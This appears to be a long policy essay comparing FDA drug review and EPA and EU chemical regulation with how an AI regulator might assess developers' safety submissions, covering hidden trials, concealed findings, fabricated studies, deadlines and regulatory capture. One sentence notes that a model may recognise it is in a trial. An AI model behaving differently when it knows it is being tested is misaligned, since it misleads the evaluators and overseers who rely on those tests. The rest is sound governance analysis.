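The FDA gets involved before the main evidence exists. A company that wants to test a drug on people must file its trial plan and may start 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. Before the largest trials, companies usually meet the FDA to discuss the design, and they can ask for its written agreement.

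The plan names the analysis the company will use and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeds. If a company measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, it could expect about one of them to look like a real effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the company then presents that outcome as the primary one, a reviewer can catch the switch by comparing the trial report with the plan on file.

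The company then applies for approval and must include information on all the trials it ran. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, but it often accepts less. Stanford researchers found that the FDA approved more than two-thirds of 2024's new drugs based on a single study (KFF Health News, *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds*, 2026).

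The agency first decides whether the application is fit to review, a check that covers the science as well as the paperwork. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 letters turning applications away at this stage and found that 84.5 per cent of the 644 reasons given were scientific deficiencies.

The most demanding step is re-analysis. The FDA receives each patient's data, and its statisticians rerun the company's main analysis and then try others. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. In the drug group, 40 drop out because of side effects, and 36 of the remaining 60 improve. In the placebo group, 10 drop out, and 36 of the remaining 90 improve. The company can truthfully report that 60 per cent of those who finished on the drug improved, compared with 40 per cent on the placebo. If the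 statisticians count everyone who started and treat the dropouts as failures, the figure is 36 per cent in both groups. A reviewer who sees only the company's percentages may not be able to do this calculation.

Inspectors may also visit trial sites and compare the records there with the data the company submitted. If the FDA decides against approval, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. If it approves the drug, it agrees with the company on a label that covers the approved uses, doses and warnings, and it may require further studies after the drug goes on sale.

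Many other regulators rely mostly on the company's analyses. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally assessed the company's reports and summary tables and asked for more analyses where it had doubts. In 2022 it began a pilot to find out whether working with the raw patient-level data would help. An AI agency that reads test scores in a system card is similarly relying on the company's analysis. The equivalent of patient-level data would be the transcript of every test run and the code that scored it.

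### Trials that disappeared from the journals

Because companies must send the FDA all their trials, outsiders can compare its files with what doctors read. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the agency, published the best-known comparison with colleagues in 2008. They looked for the published version of every trial in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants it had approved. There were 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

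| The FDA's own judgement | Trials | Published to match it | Published as positive despite it | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94 per cent, favoured the drug being tested. The FDA's reviewers knew that the figure for the full set of trials was 38 of 74, or 51 per cent. The drugs' average effect was 32 per cent larger in the published trials than in the full set, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

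Besides the missing trials, some published trials looked better in the journals than in the FDA's data. Fluoxetine (Prozac) had no unpublished trials, yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows that its effect was 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. For nefazodone the gap was 41 per cent. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* extended the comparison to 105 trials and found ten negative trials that journals had reported as positive, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one.

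This is strong evidence that a duty to submit everything is effective against selective testing. But the FDA had seen the failed trials and approved all 12 drugs anyway. Its standard required convincing positive trials, usually two, but did not require that most trials succeed. Complete evidence improves a decision only if bad results carry some weight under the approval standard.

For years the agency's knowledge also did little to help doctors. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* relied on FDA reviews that had to be requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and even those lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat a placebo.

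### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA turns down a drug, it gives its reasons in a confidential letter, and the company can describe the decision publicly in its own words. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who had access to the letters, compared 61 sent between 2008 and 2013 with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no release, and in another 13 the release matched none of the letter's statements. The releases conveyed 93 (14 per cent) of the letters' 687 statements about deficiencies. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. Companies are even less open about applications that the FDA refuses to review. Chahal and colleagues found that they disclosed 16 of the 103 refusal letters and 5 per cent of the reasons.

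In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, and that September it released 89 more and promised to publish future ones promptly. Analysts told BioSpace (*FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*) that companies had since become more forthcoming about rejections. That is plausible, since investors can now catch a misleading summary, but it is the analysts' impression, and nobody has yet repeated Lurie's count to test it.

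The FDA stopped releasing drug rejection letters in April 2026 after an unnamed company complained in a formal petition that firms had too little say and that the agency had failed to black out some commercial secrets, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that officials planned to propose a rule in October to give the disclosures a firmer legal basis. The releases still appeared to be on hold in mid-November, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

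An AI agency that wants to publish its objections should first get that power written into law, because otherwise the objections may stay hidden. *New drug submissions in Canada* found 11 cases in which a company withdrew its application after Health Canada identified deficiencies that would have prevented approval, and the public could usually learn little or nothing about those deficiencies.

### Rofecoxib

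The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck hoped to show that it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, so it ran a trial called VIGOR in which about 8,000 arthritis patients took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but about five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the other group's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them.

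The FDA knew about three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group that the published article left out, because Merck had reported them to the agency. The journal issued a formal warning about the omission only in December 2005. But the FDA could not order a company to change a label at the time. It discussed the heart attacks with outside advisers in February 2001, and the label did not include them until April 2002. Another Merck trial, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, settled the question of cause. Unlike the earlier trial, it used a placebo. Forty-six patients taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after selling it for more than five years.

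Merck may also have kept important results from the agency. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had consulted for people suing the company, examined documents from the lawsuits. They reported in 2008 that an April 2001 Merck analysis had found about three times the death rate on rofecoxib as on placebo in trials of patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. The figures Merck gave the FDA that July mostly left out deaths after patients had stopped taking the drug, which made the difference look smaller.

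The FDA needed a trial with the right comparison, the company's internal analysis, and the power to act on a drug already on sale. More statisticians would not have provided most of these. In 2007, Congress gave the agency some of the power it lacked over drugs already on sale by allowing it to order safety studies and label changes.

### Problems that appear after approval

Even an honest company and a perfect reviewer will miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of producing even one case. AI testers have a much harder time showing that a system meets a threshold like the one in Buhl and colleagues' example, a one-in-ten-million annual chance of a mass-casualty event.

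Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked safety problems in the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them, or 32 per cent, had at least one serious safety event after approval, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the strongest kind on a label) or a public safety alert. Only three products were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

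The rate is higher when the FDA accepts weaker evidence. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm later that patients do better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 (69 per cent) later had a safety action. Most of these were new warnings, a milder category that Downing's team did not count, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

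A later warning may show that the agency responded to side effects doctors reported, not that its reviewers made a mistake. But the system depends on companies completing the follow-up studies they promise, and they have less reason to hurry once a drug is on sale. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports an analysis of FDA data that found hundreds of these studies behind schedule. The FDA's own report for the 2024 fiscal year concluded that most manufacturers were meeting their obligations (Eglovitch, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, 2026). Both can be true, because a small share of a large number of studies can still be hundreds. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (2026) found that overdue confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals were still common in January 2026, and that some concerned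 diseases affecting tens of thousands of patients.

### One site in a hundred

Re-analysis cannot help if someone invented the patients. The FDA sends inspectors to look for this, but the inspector general estimated in 2007 that they had reached only about 1 per cent of trial sites from 2000 to 2005. The FDA had no list of the trials under way, so the inspector general had to divide the agency's 2,856 inspections by a number drawn from another government registry.

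About 200 investigators were trained to do these inspections, and most also had other work. Three-quarters of the inspections were routine, and these mostly covered finished trials. Data checks usually took place two or three years after the trial ended. The FDA replied that inspections were only part of its work, and that reviewing the plan before a trial starts does more to protect participants. That is a reasonable answer about participants' safety, but reviewing the plan cannot establish whether staff recorded the results honestly.

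A later investigation found similar rates. In 2008 the FDA inspected 1.9 per cent of American sites and 0.7 per cent of foreign ones, although foreign sites had more than three-quarters of the patients, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*. These figures understate the checking, because the agency can choose the sites that matter most to a result. An AI regulator could likewise pick a few of a developer's tests and check their logs in full, but it would first need a complete list of the tests.

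### Fees and deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA and the agency commits to faster decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs.

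Critics objected that the FDA would come to depend on the companies it regulates, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. The deadlines may have been a more immediate problem. The FDA faces no legal penalty for missing them, but the fee programme expires unless Congress renews it every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to meet them.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect of this pressure by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14 per cent of the first group later had severe safety problems, against 3 per cent of the second. FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, found errors in the data and disputed the conclusion. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the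 FDA's own records. In the corrected figures, 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few warnings could noticeably change the result. *News Briefs* reports that drugs approved after the deadline were safer than those approved at the deadline. If the pattern arose because reviewers took longer over risky drugs, the later approvals should have been at least as dangerous. Rofecoxib was among the drugs approved at the deadline.

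Two later studies support the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA cuts short its final discussions about labelling and risk management. Downing's team also found more safety events among drugs approved close to a deadline, but fewer among those with reviews shorter than 200 days. The danger therefore seems greatest when time runs out while reviewers still have questions, rather than whenever a review is fast, since easy cases can go through quickly. None of these studies was an experiment, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may still do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

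### The FDA since 2025

The agency now has fewer people to do this work. It lost many staff to layoffs and early retirements in 2025 and had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Its commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned, and the president's nominee to replace him was awaiting confirmation. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expected the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of the president's term.

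Makary had also launched a "national priority voucher" programme that promised chosen companies a decision within one or two months. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *This Week* that FDA staff worried politics would influence the programme. The agency had quietly shelved it by November 2026. These events show that an agency can lose within a year much of the technical capacity it spent decades building. It is too early to say whether any of them has made approved drugs less safe, since such problems typically take years to appear.

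### An FDA for AI

The Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an AI approval system modelled on the FDA's, according to Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Carpenter and Carson Ezell had examined the idea two years earlier in "An FDA for AI?". They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and they doubt that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier models.

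An AI product is harder to define than a drug. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that a drug is a stable compound, whereas an AI system can change through updates, retraining or a new setting. A regulator could approve a particular set of weights and require a new application for any important change. The FDA already does something similar for medical devices that contain AI, by letting manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future updates. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because customers can connect the model to new tools without changing its weights.

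The FDA approves a drug for a stated disease and dose. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but a trained person still decides whether the patient should take it. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of approved uses. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would instead write a list of safety requirements for each model, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model meets each one. By the proposal's own account, nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments to test them.

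The third difficulty is with controlled trials. The FDA can compare outcomes for patients who took a drug with those for similar patients who did not. A researcher could likewise test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help. But Carpenter and Ezell stress that with frontier AI nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. The harm may also spread to people who never used the product, and several companies may share responsibility for it if one trains a model, another modifies it and a third sells the service. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is in a trial.

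The lack of a veto is the easiest difference to remove, because a legislature could create one. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute proposed on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers. Some advocates want control to begin even earlier, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally without selling it. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing this in, with companies first notifying the government of a planned run, later submitting a risk assessment, and eventually waiting for approval. The FDA's 30-day wait before human trials is a precedent for regulating experiments as well as sales.

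Time is a harder problem, because a normal drug review takes ten months and AI developers often replace their best model sooner than that. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that an AI licensing scheme would necessarily be more flexible than older regimes, but nothing in the FDA's history makes that inevitable. The agency became faster when it received more money and staff, and the deadlines that came with them may have made some of its decisions worse.

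One rival model would give the industry a larger role. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that AI companies and the US administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Such a body could pay salaries closer to the industry's and might hire experts more easily. But FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it supervises, so an AI version would probably depend on industry money even more than the FDA does.

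## Chemical approval: review with little data and little time

The officials who review new industrial chemicals at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often have little more than a description of the molecule and the company's plans for it, whereas FDA reviewers start with clinical trial results. The EPA officials also have a short deadline and too few specialists, so their position is closer than the FDA's to that of an AI agency reading a risk report.

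### The 90-day review

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice gives the chemical's structure, expected production volume, intended uses and by-products, and describes how workers and the environment may be exposed to it. The company must include any health and environmental test results it already has, but it does not have to run new tests. Under the original law, it could begin selling the chemical after 90 days if the EPA raised no objection, as *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains.

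In the 2000s the EPA estimated that only about 15 per cent of notices came with health or safety test results. The rule gave companies a reason not to test, because they had to hand over any bad result. The EPA could also infer very little from a missing result, since most companies had none to submit.

When test data were missing, reviewers relied on predictions. They looked for already-tested chemicals with a similar structure, and they used computer models to estimate how quickly the new chemical would break down or how much of it workers would inhale. If a new solvent differed only slightly from one known to damage the liver, they assumed it might damage the liver too. In the early 1990s the EPA and European authorities checked this method on more than 100 chemicals that companies had tested under European rules. It was good at identifying substances that break down slowly, but less good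 at predicting some other properties, such as how readily a chemical evaporates. AI developers reason similarly when they argue that an updated model needs little testing because the previous version was safe. The argument is weakest when the new product differs from its predecessor in an unexpected way.

Before Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA made a formal finding on about 20 per cent of notices and let the other chemicals go on sale without one, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Since then, companies have had to wait for a finding on every new chemical. The EPA can now find that it has too little information and restrict or forbid production until the company supplies more. But Congress still did not require a basic set of toxicity tests with each notice.

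By April 2025 the EPA had completed 2,267 notices under the new law. It allowed 34 per cent of the chemicals without restrictions and 44 per cent with them, and companies withdrew another 21 per cent. The EPA blocked only 23 chemicals, either outright or until the company ran more tests, and a federal court later overturned nine of those orders.

The results varied greatly from year to year. The EPA cleared 66 per cent of the notices it completed in fiscal 2019 without restrictions, but only 14 per cent in fiscal 2023. The mix of chemicals may have changed, but the EPA's leaders and some of its assumptions also changed. In its reviews of chemicals already on the market, for example, the EPA had assumed that workers always wear suitable protective equipment. After it dropped that assumption in 2021, some of its conclusions about eight of the first ten chemicals changed. An AI safety submission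 may likewise depend on an assumption about behaviour, such as that customers will keep the developer's safeguards switched on, and a generalist can question that without technical training.

### Two assessors and 500 submissions

The EPA estimates that the 2016 reform increased its workload about fivefold, but its funding stayed roughly level for the next six years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53 and 90 per cent took more than six months.

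EPA officials mainly blamed a shortage of staff. The office responsible had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors. It received 513 notices and exemption requests that fiscal year, so each assessor would have had to finish about one every working day to keep up. The division planned to have about 11 assessors, but new ones need long training before they can work alone. The EPA caused some of the shortage itself when a 2020 reorganisation moved about 15 per cent of the new-chemicals staff to other work.

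Companies also caused delays by sending information late, which forced the EPA to redo its risk assessments, sometimes more than once. This could add months to a review. The EPA does not consider most of these reviews late, because companies may suspend the 90-day clock and almost all of them did. Presumably they preferred a longer wait to a quick decision that restricted their product.

Some reviewers came under pressure from their own managers. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) concerns five scientists who complained of retaliation between 2019 and 2022 after expressing differing scientific opinions. The inspector general upheld three scientists' complaints, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. Managers had passed scientists over for promotion, given them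 lower performance ratings or reassigned them. E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* reports that agency leaders had also called the assessors too "conservative". The EPA replied that the events began under the previous administration, whose political leaders had put intense pressure on managers and scientists to approve chemicals faster.

An EPA official who oversaw new chemicals during part of that period remembers it as a success. She told Rizzuto, in *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, that the backlog fell from 500 applications in 2019 to 200 in 2021. Both accounts can be accurate, because a shorter queue doesn't show whether reviewers became more efficient or asked fewer questions. The inspector general's findings give reason to suspect that at least some felt unable to ask.

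The queue has since grown again. The EPA had 564 cases under review in April 2025, including exemption requests. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports 584 in January 2026 and 571 in June. The EPA has promised faster reviews but has not become noticeably more lenient, since by the time of that update it had found only 13 new substances or uses unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk in 2026.

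Funding for the reviews is also uncertain. In September 2026, Congress passed a stopgap spending law that extended the EPA's authority to charge companies fees, which was due to expire on the 30th (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Congress still had a longer renewal on its agenda in mid-November (Aidala, 2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). House and Senate committees have drafted changes that would speed up the review of some kinds of chemical (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *The Chemical Compound*). Other groups think the EPA is already approving too much, and in August two of them sued over its approval of two chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

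### The cost of delay

Chemical industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so slow reviews can harm the public by keeping people exposed to the older products. By law, a new chemical has to wait for the EPA's review, while an existing one can stay on sale as the EPA studies it.

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed had experienced delays, and that six said the review process gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check all of the companies' claims. But the delays are real. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, counted 416 of 453 notices past the 90-day deadline in late May, 307 of which had been waiting for more than a year. EPA figures show that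 companies now submit fewer than half as many notices as in fiscal 2017, although slow reviews may not be the only reason.

The industry's claim that newer chemicals are usually safer is the weak point in its case. DuPont developed GenX to replace PFOA, a chemical it had used to make Teflon, and the EPA allowed GenX in 2009 under an order with conditions. Researchers later found GenX in a North Carolina river that supplies drinking water, and in 2021 the EPA concluded from animal studies that small daily doses could damage the liver. An environmental group told GAO that speed is the wrong measure of the EPA's performance, and that companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information at the start.

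AI developers can make the same argument for a new model with better safeguards than the old one. A regulator can reasonably ask for a comparison of the two models on the same tests as evidence. It should also ask whether the developer will withdraw the old model, because otherwise the new model's risk is added to the old one's.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union made companies responsible for producing evidence. Under REACH, its main chemicals law since 2007, a company must register any chemical that it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year, including chemicals that were already on the market. Under the law's "no data, no market" rule, the company can't sell these chemicals until it registers them. The required tests increase with the quantity.

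In practice a company can enter the market with poor data. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first checks, largely by computer, that the dossier is complete, and then issues a registration number. That number is not an approval, and ECHA examines the content of only some dossiers. The law required it to check at least 5 per cent of them until 2020, when the European Commission raised the minimum to 20 per cent.

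ECHA found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the dossiers it examined closely in 2018. It had chosen many of them because it expected problems, so the figure does not describe dossiers in general. In 2015 the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency published a broader screening of about 1,800 dossiers for the chemicals sold in the largest quantities. They found that 58 per cent failed at least one of the requirements they checked.

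Screening could not settle many of the remaining cases, because the company had argued that a test was unnecessary or had used results from a similar chemical. Someone with the right expertise had to decide whether each argument was good enough. A rule that demands data therefore helps a regulator with few experts to reject an empty dossier, but a company can replace the missing data with an argument that takes an expert to assess.

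### Concealment: DuPont and PFOA

PFOA was already in use when TSCA took effect, so it never went through the review for new chemicals. But the law requires companies to tell the EPA immediately about information which reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk.

In 1981 DuPont learned from its supplier, 3M, that a rat study suggested PFOA might cause eye defects before birth. DuPont looked at a small group of babies born to women who worked at its Teflon plant in West Virginia and found two with eye or facial defects. It also learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and a few years later it found the chemical in local tap water. DuPont did not report these findings to the EPA at the time.

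The EPA learned much of this in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing a farmer whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill. Bilott had obtained the company's internal documents through the lawsuit. The EPA accused DuPont of breaking the reporting rule, and in 2005 the company settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability. DuPont maintained that it had not been required to report the findings.

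Two babies in a small group could have been a coincidence. A panel of epidemiologists, set up under a separate legal settlement, later studied tens of thousands of people living near the plant. It found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects, but found probable links with six other conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. An early report of an ambiguous finding might have started that research many years sooner.

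A duty to report also depends on someone reading the reports. The EPA had to assemble a team to clear a backlog of more than 3,000 such notices, according to Mondaq's *EPA Announces Clearance of Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications*.

### Selective submission: pesticides and brain development

EU law requires a company seeking approval for a pesticide to submit every toxicity study it has carried out. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (2023), Axel Mie and Christina Rudén checked whether companies obeyed. They used studies that test whether a pesticide harms the developing brain by exposing pregnant rats to it and examining their offspring. They took 35 such studies that companies had given to the EPA and looked for them in the European dossiers for the same pesticides.

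Nine of the 35 studies were missing. Mie and Rudén judged that seven of the nine had affected or could have affected a regulatory decision. Some companies replied that they had done the studies to meet American requirements and that the EU had not required them. This does not explain why they left the results out of dossiers that had to include every study. In the subtitle of its response, *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023), BfR also took the position that manufacturers should submit all available studies.

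The European authorities could have found the omissions by comparing lists with the EPA, which Rudén called "low-hanging fruit" in an interview with AFP (2023). She considered it more important to transfer responsibility for testing from the companies to public authorities.

A comparison can reveal a study only if at least one regulator has received it. An EU rule now closes part of this gap. Since March 2021, companies and laboratories have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of studies for pesticide applications before starting them. If a company later leaves one out without a good reason, the authority can treat the application as invalid. An official can check for omissions by comparing the list of notified studies with the list of studies in the application.

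### Copied judgement: glyphosate

The EU assigns the first assessment of a pesticide to a member state. Germany did this work when the approval of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, came up for renewal, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on human health. In 2019 Stefan Weber, who investigates plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at the environmental group Global 2000, examined BfR's text for members of the European Parliament. They found that about half of the text in the chapters on published health studies came from the companies' application without attribution. BfR had also copied the companies' explanation of how they had evaluated the studies, so readers would have taken it for BfR's own method.

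BfR rejected the accusation of deception. It said its experts had checked the original studies, and that authorities normally adopt an applicant's text where they agree with it and add comments where they do not.

This is a reasonable defence, because rewriting an accurate summary would take up the reviewers' time without making it more accurate. The copying also does not show that BfR reached the wrong conclusion. In 2017 ECHA's risk committee also concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it probably carcinogenic two years earlier. But readers of the German assessment could not tell which passages BfR had tested and which it had accepted without testing. Officials in other countries who relied on the assessment may have mistaken some of the applicants' views for BfR's independent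 judgment.

### Fabrication: Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States in the 1970s. Companies paid it to test drugs, pesticides and other products, and sent its reports to the FDA and the EPA.

In 1976 an FDA scientist named Adrian Gross became suspicious of a laboratory's report on a rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Investigators visited the laboratory, examined its records and found that staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with live ones without saying so. In one room, a faulty watering system had drowned animals. American and Canadian regulators spent years auditing the laboratory's studies and judged roughly seven in ten of those they examined invalid. A jury convicted three former laboratory officials of fraud in 1983.

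The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice. A laboratory must write a plan before each study, put one person in charge, keep the original records and samples, and have a separate unit check the work. Government inspectors may compare the final report with those records. The EPA and many other countries adopted similar rules.

Good Laboratory Practice makes fabrication harder because anyone faking a study has to forge a consistent set of records as well as the report. But the rules, like any compliance audit, do not stop a laboratory from running a test too small or too insensitive to detect harm.

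### If the submission is all the regulator has

An AI agency that reads only what developers send it would be exposed to all four failures, and each calls for a different response.

Concealed findings usually come to light through employees or lawsuits. Internal documents revealed what DuPont knew about PFOA and, later, Merck's analysis of deaths on rofecoxib. An agency can therefore follow lawsuits against AI developers and give employees a safe way to contact it. It can also ask a developer precise questions about its internal findings, including ambiguous findings, so that the developer cannot decide alone what counts as a serious risk.

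The agency can look for selective submission by comparing a developer's documents across jurisdictions. The AI Office could compare a developer's model report with its system card and its published reports in California, and ask about any test that appears in only one of them. A clerk could do much of this work. Confidential documents are harder to compare because agencies would need legal permission to exchange them. A register of planned tests would also reveal some tests that the developer never submitted anywhere.

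To avoid copying the developer's judgement, officials can record which statements they checked, how they checked them, and which they accepted without checking. This takes little time, and other governments can use the record to decide how far to rely on the assessment. The same applies to summaries written by an AI assistant, because even a fluent summary of a developer's report only restates the developer's account.

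To catch fabrication, an agency needs original records to spot-check, as FDA inspectors do at trial sites. It can also repeat some of the developer's tests. AI regulators can do this faster than the EPA, because a long-term rat study takes about two years to repeat, while many AI tests take hours or days if the agency has access to the same version of the model.

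## Regulatory capture and how it differs from lack of expertise

The EPA's new-chemicals office had too few assessors, and its managers retaliated against three scientists who disagreed with them. Hiring more assessors would have eased the shortage, but they would have worked for the same managers. An AI agency may have either problem. If it accepts a weak safety submission, its reviewers may have missed the weakness, or noticed it and let it pass because of the industry's influence.

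Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. This definition comes largely from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Carpenter and Moss do not count a single bad decision as capture, and they require that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

They treat capture as a matter of degree. When it is weak, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. When it is strong, the public would gain if the government abolished the agency or replaced it entirely.

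### How companies gain influence

In the classic account of regulatory capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. His examples included state limits on the weight of trucks, which helped the railways, and occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. Companies rarely need to pay bribes, because they can donate to a politician who oversees the agency, and an official may hope for a job at one of the companies later.

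In a 1991 model, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole place an agency between a legislature and a company. The agency sometimes discovers a fact that would cost the company money, and sometimes discovers nothing. It can't invent a discovery, but the company will reward it for hiding one. Since the agency reports finding nothing in either case, the legislature can't tell whether it is captured or ignorant.

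To keep the agency honest, the legislature has to make reporting a discovery worth at least as much to the official as hiding it. Suppose a finding would cost a developer $10 million, so the developer would spend up to that much to keep it hidden. Favours such as future jobs are an inefficient way to pay someone, so assume each dollar the developer spends is worth only 20 cents to the official. An honest report must then be worth $2 million to the official. Few governments would pay that much, but a government can also reduce how much a developer stands to lose from any one finding.

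Companies can also gain control of a regulator by supplying more information than anyone else can process. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture and finds the conditions for it in the EPA's pollution rulemaking. US law requires agencies to consider every comment on a proposed rule, but hardly limits how long or technical the comments may be. As the file grows, groups with less money drop out, and the agency hears mostly from the industry. According to Wagner, this can happen even if the officials are determined to resist and the companies are not trying to manipulate them.

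*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines why US bank regulators relaxed so many rules before the 2008 crash. Kwak suggests that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially (quoted in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication). These officials may sincerely believe they are serving the public. An AI official who studied alongside a developer's researchers and admires their work might accept an assurance from them that would not persuade a stranger.

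### What counts as proof

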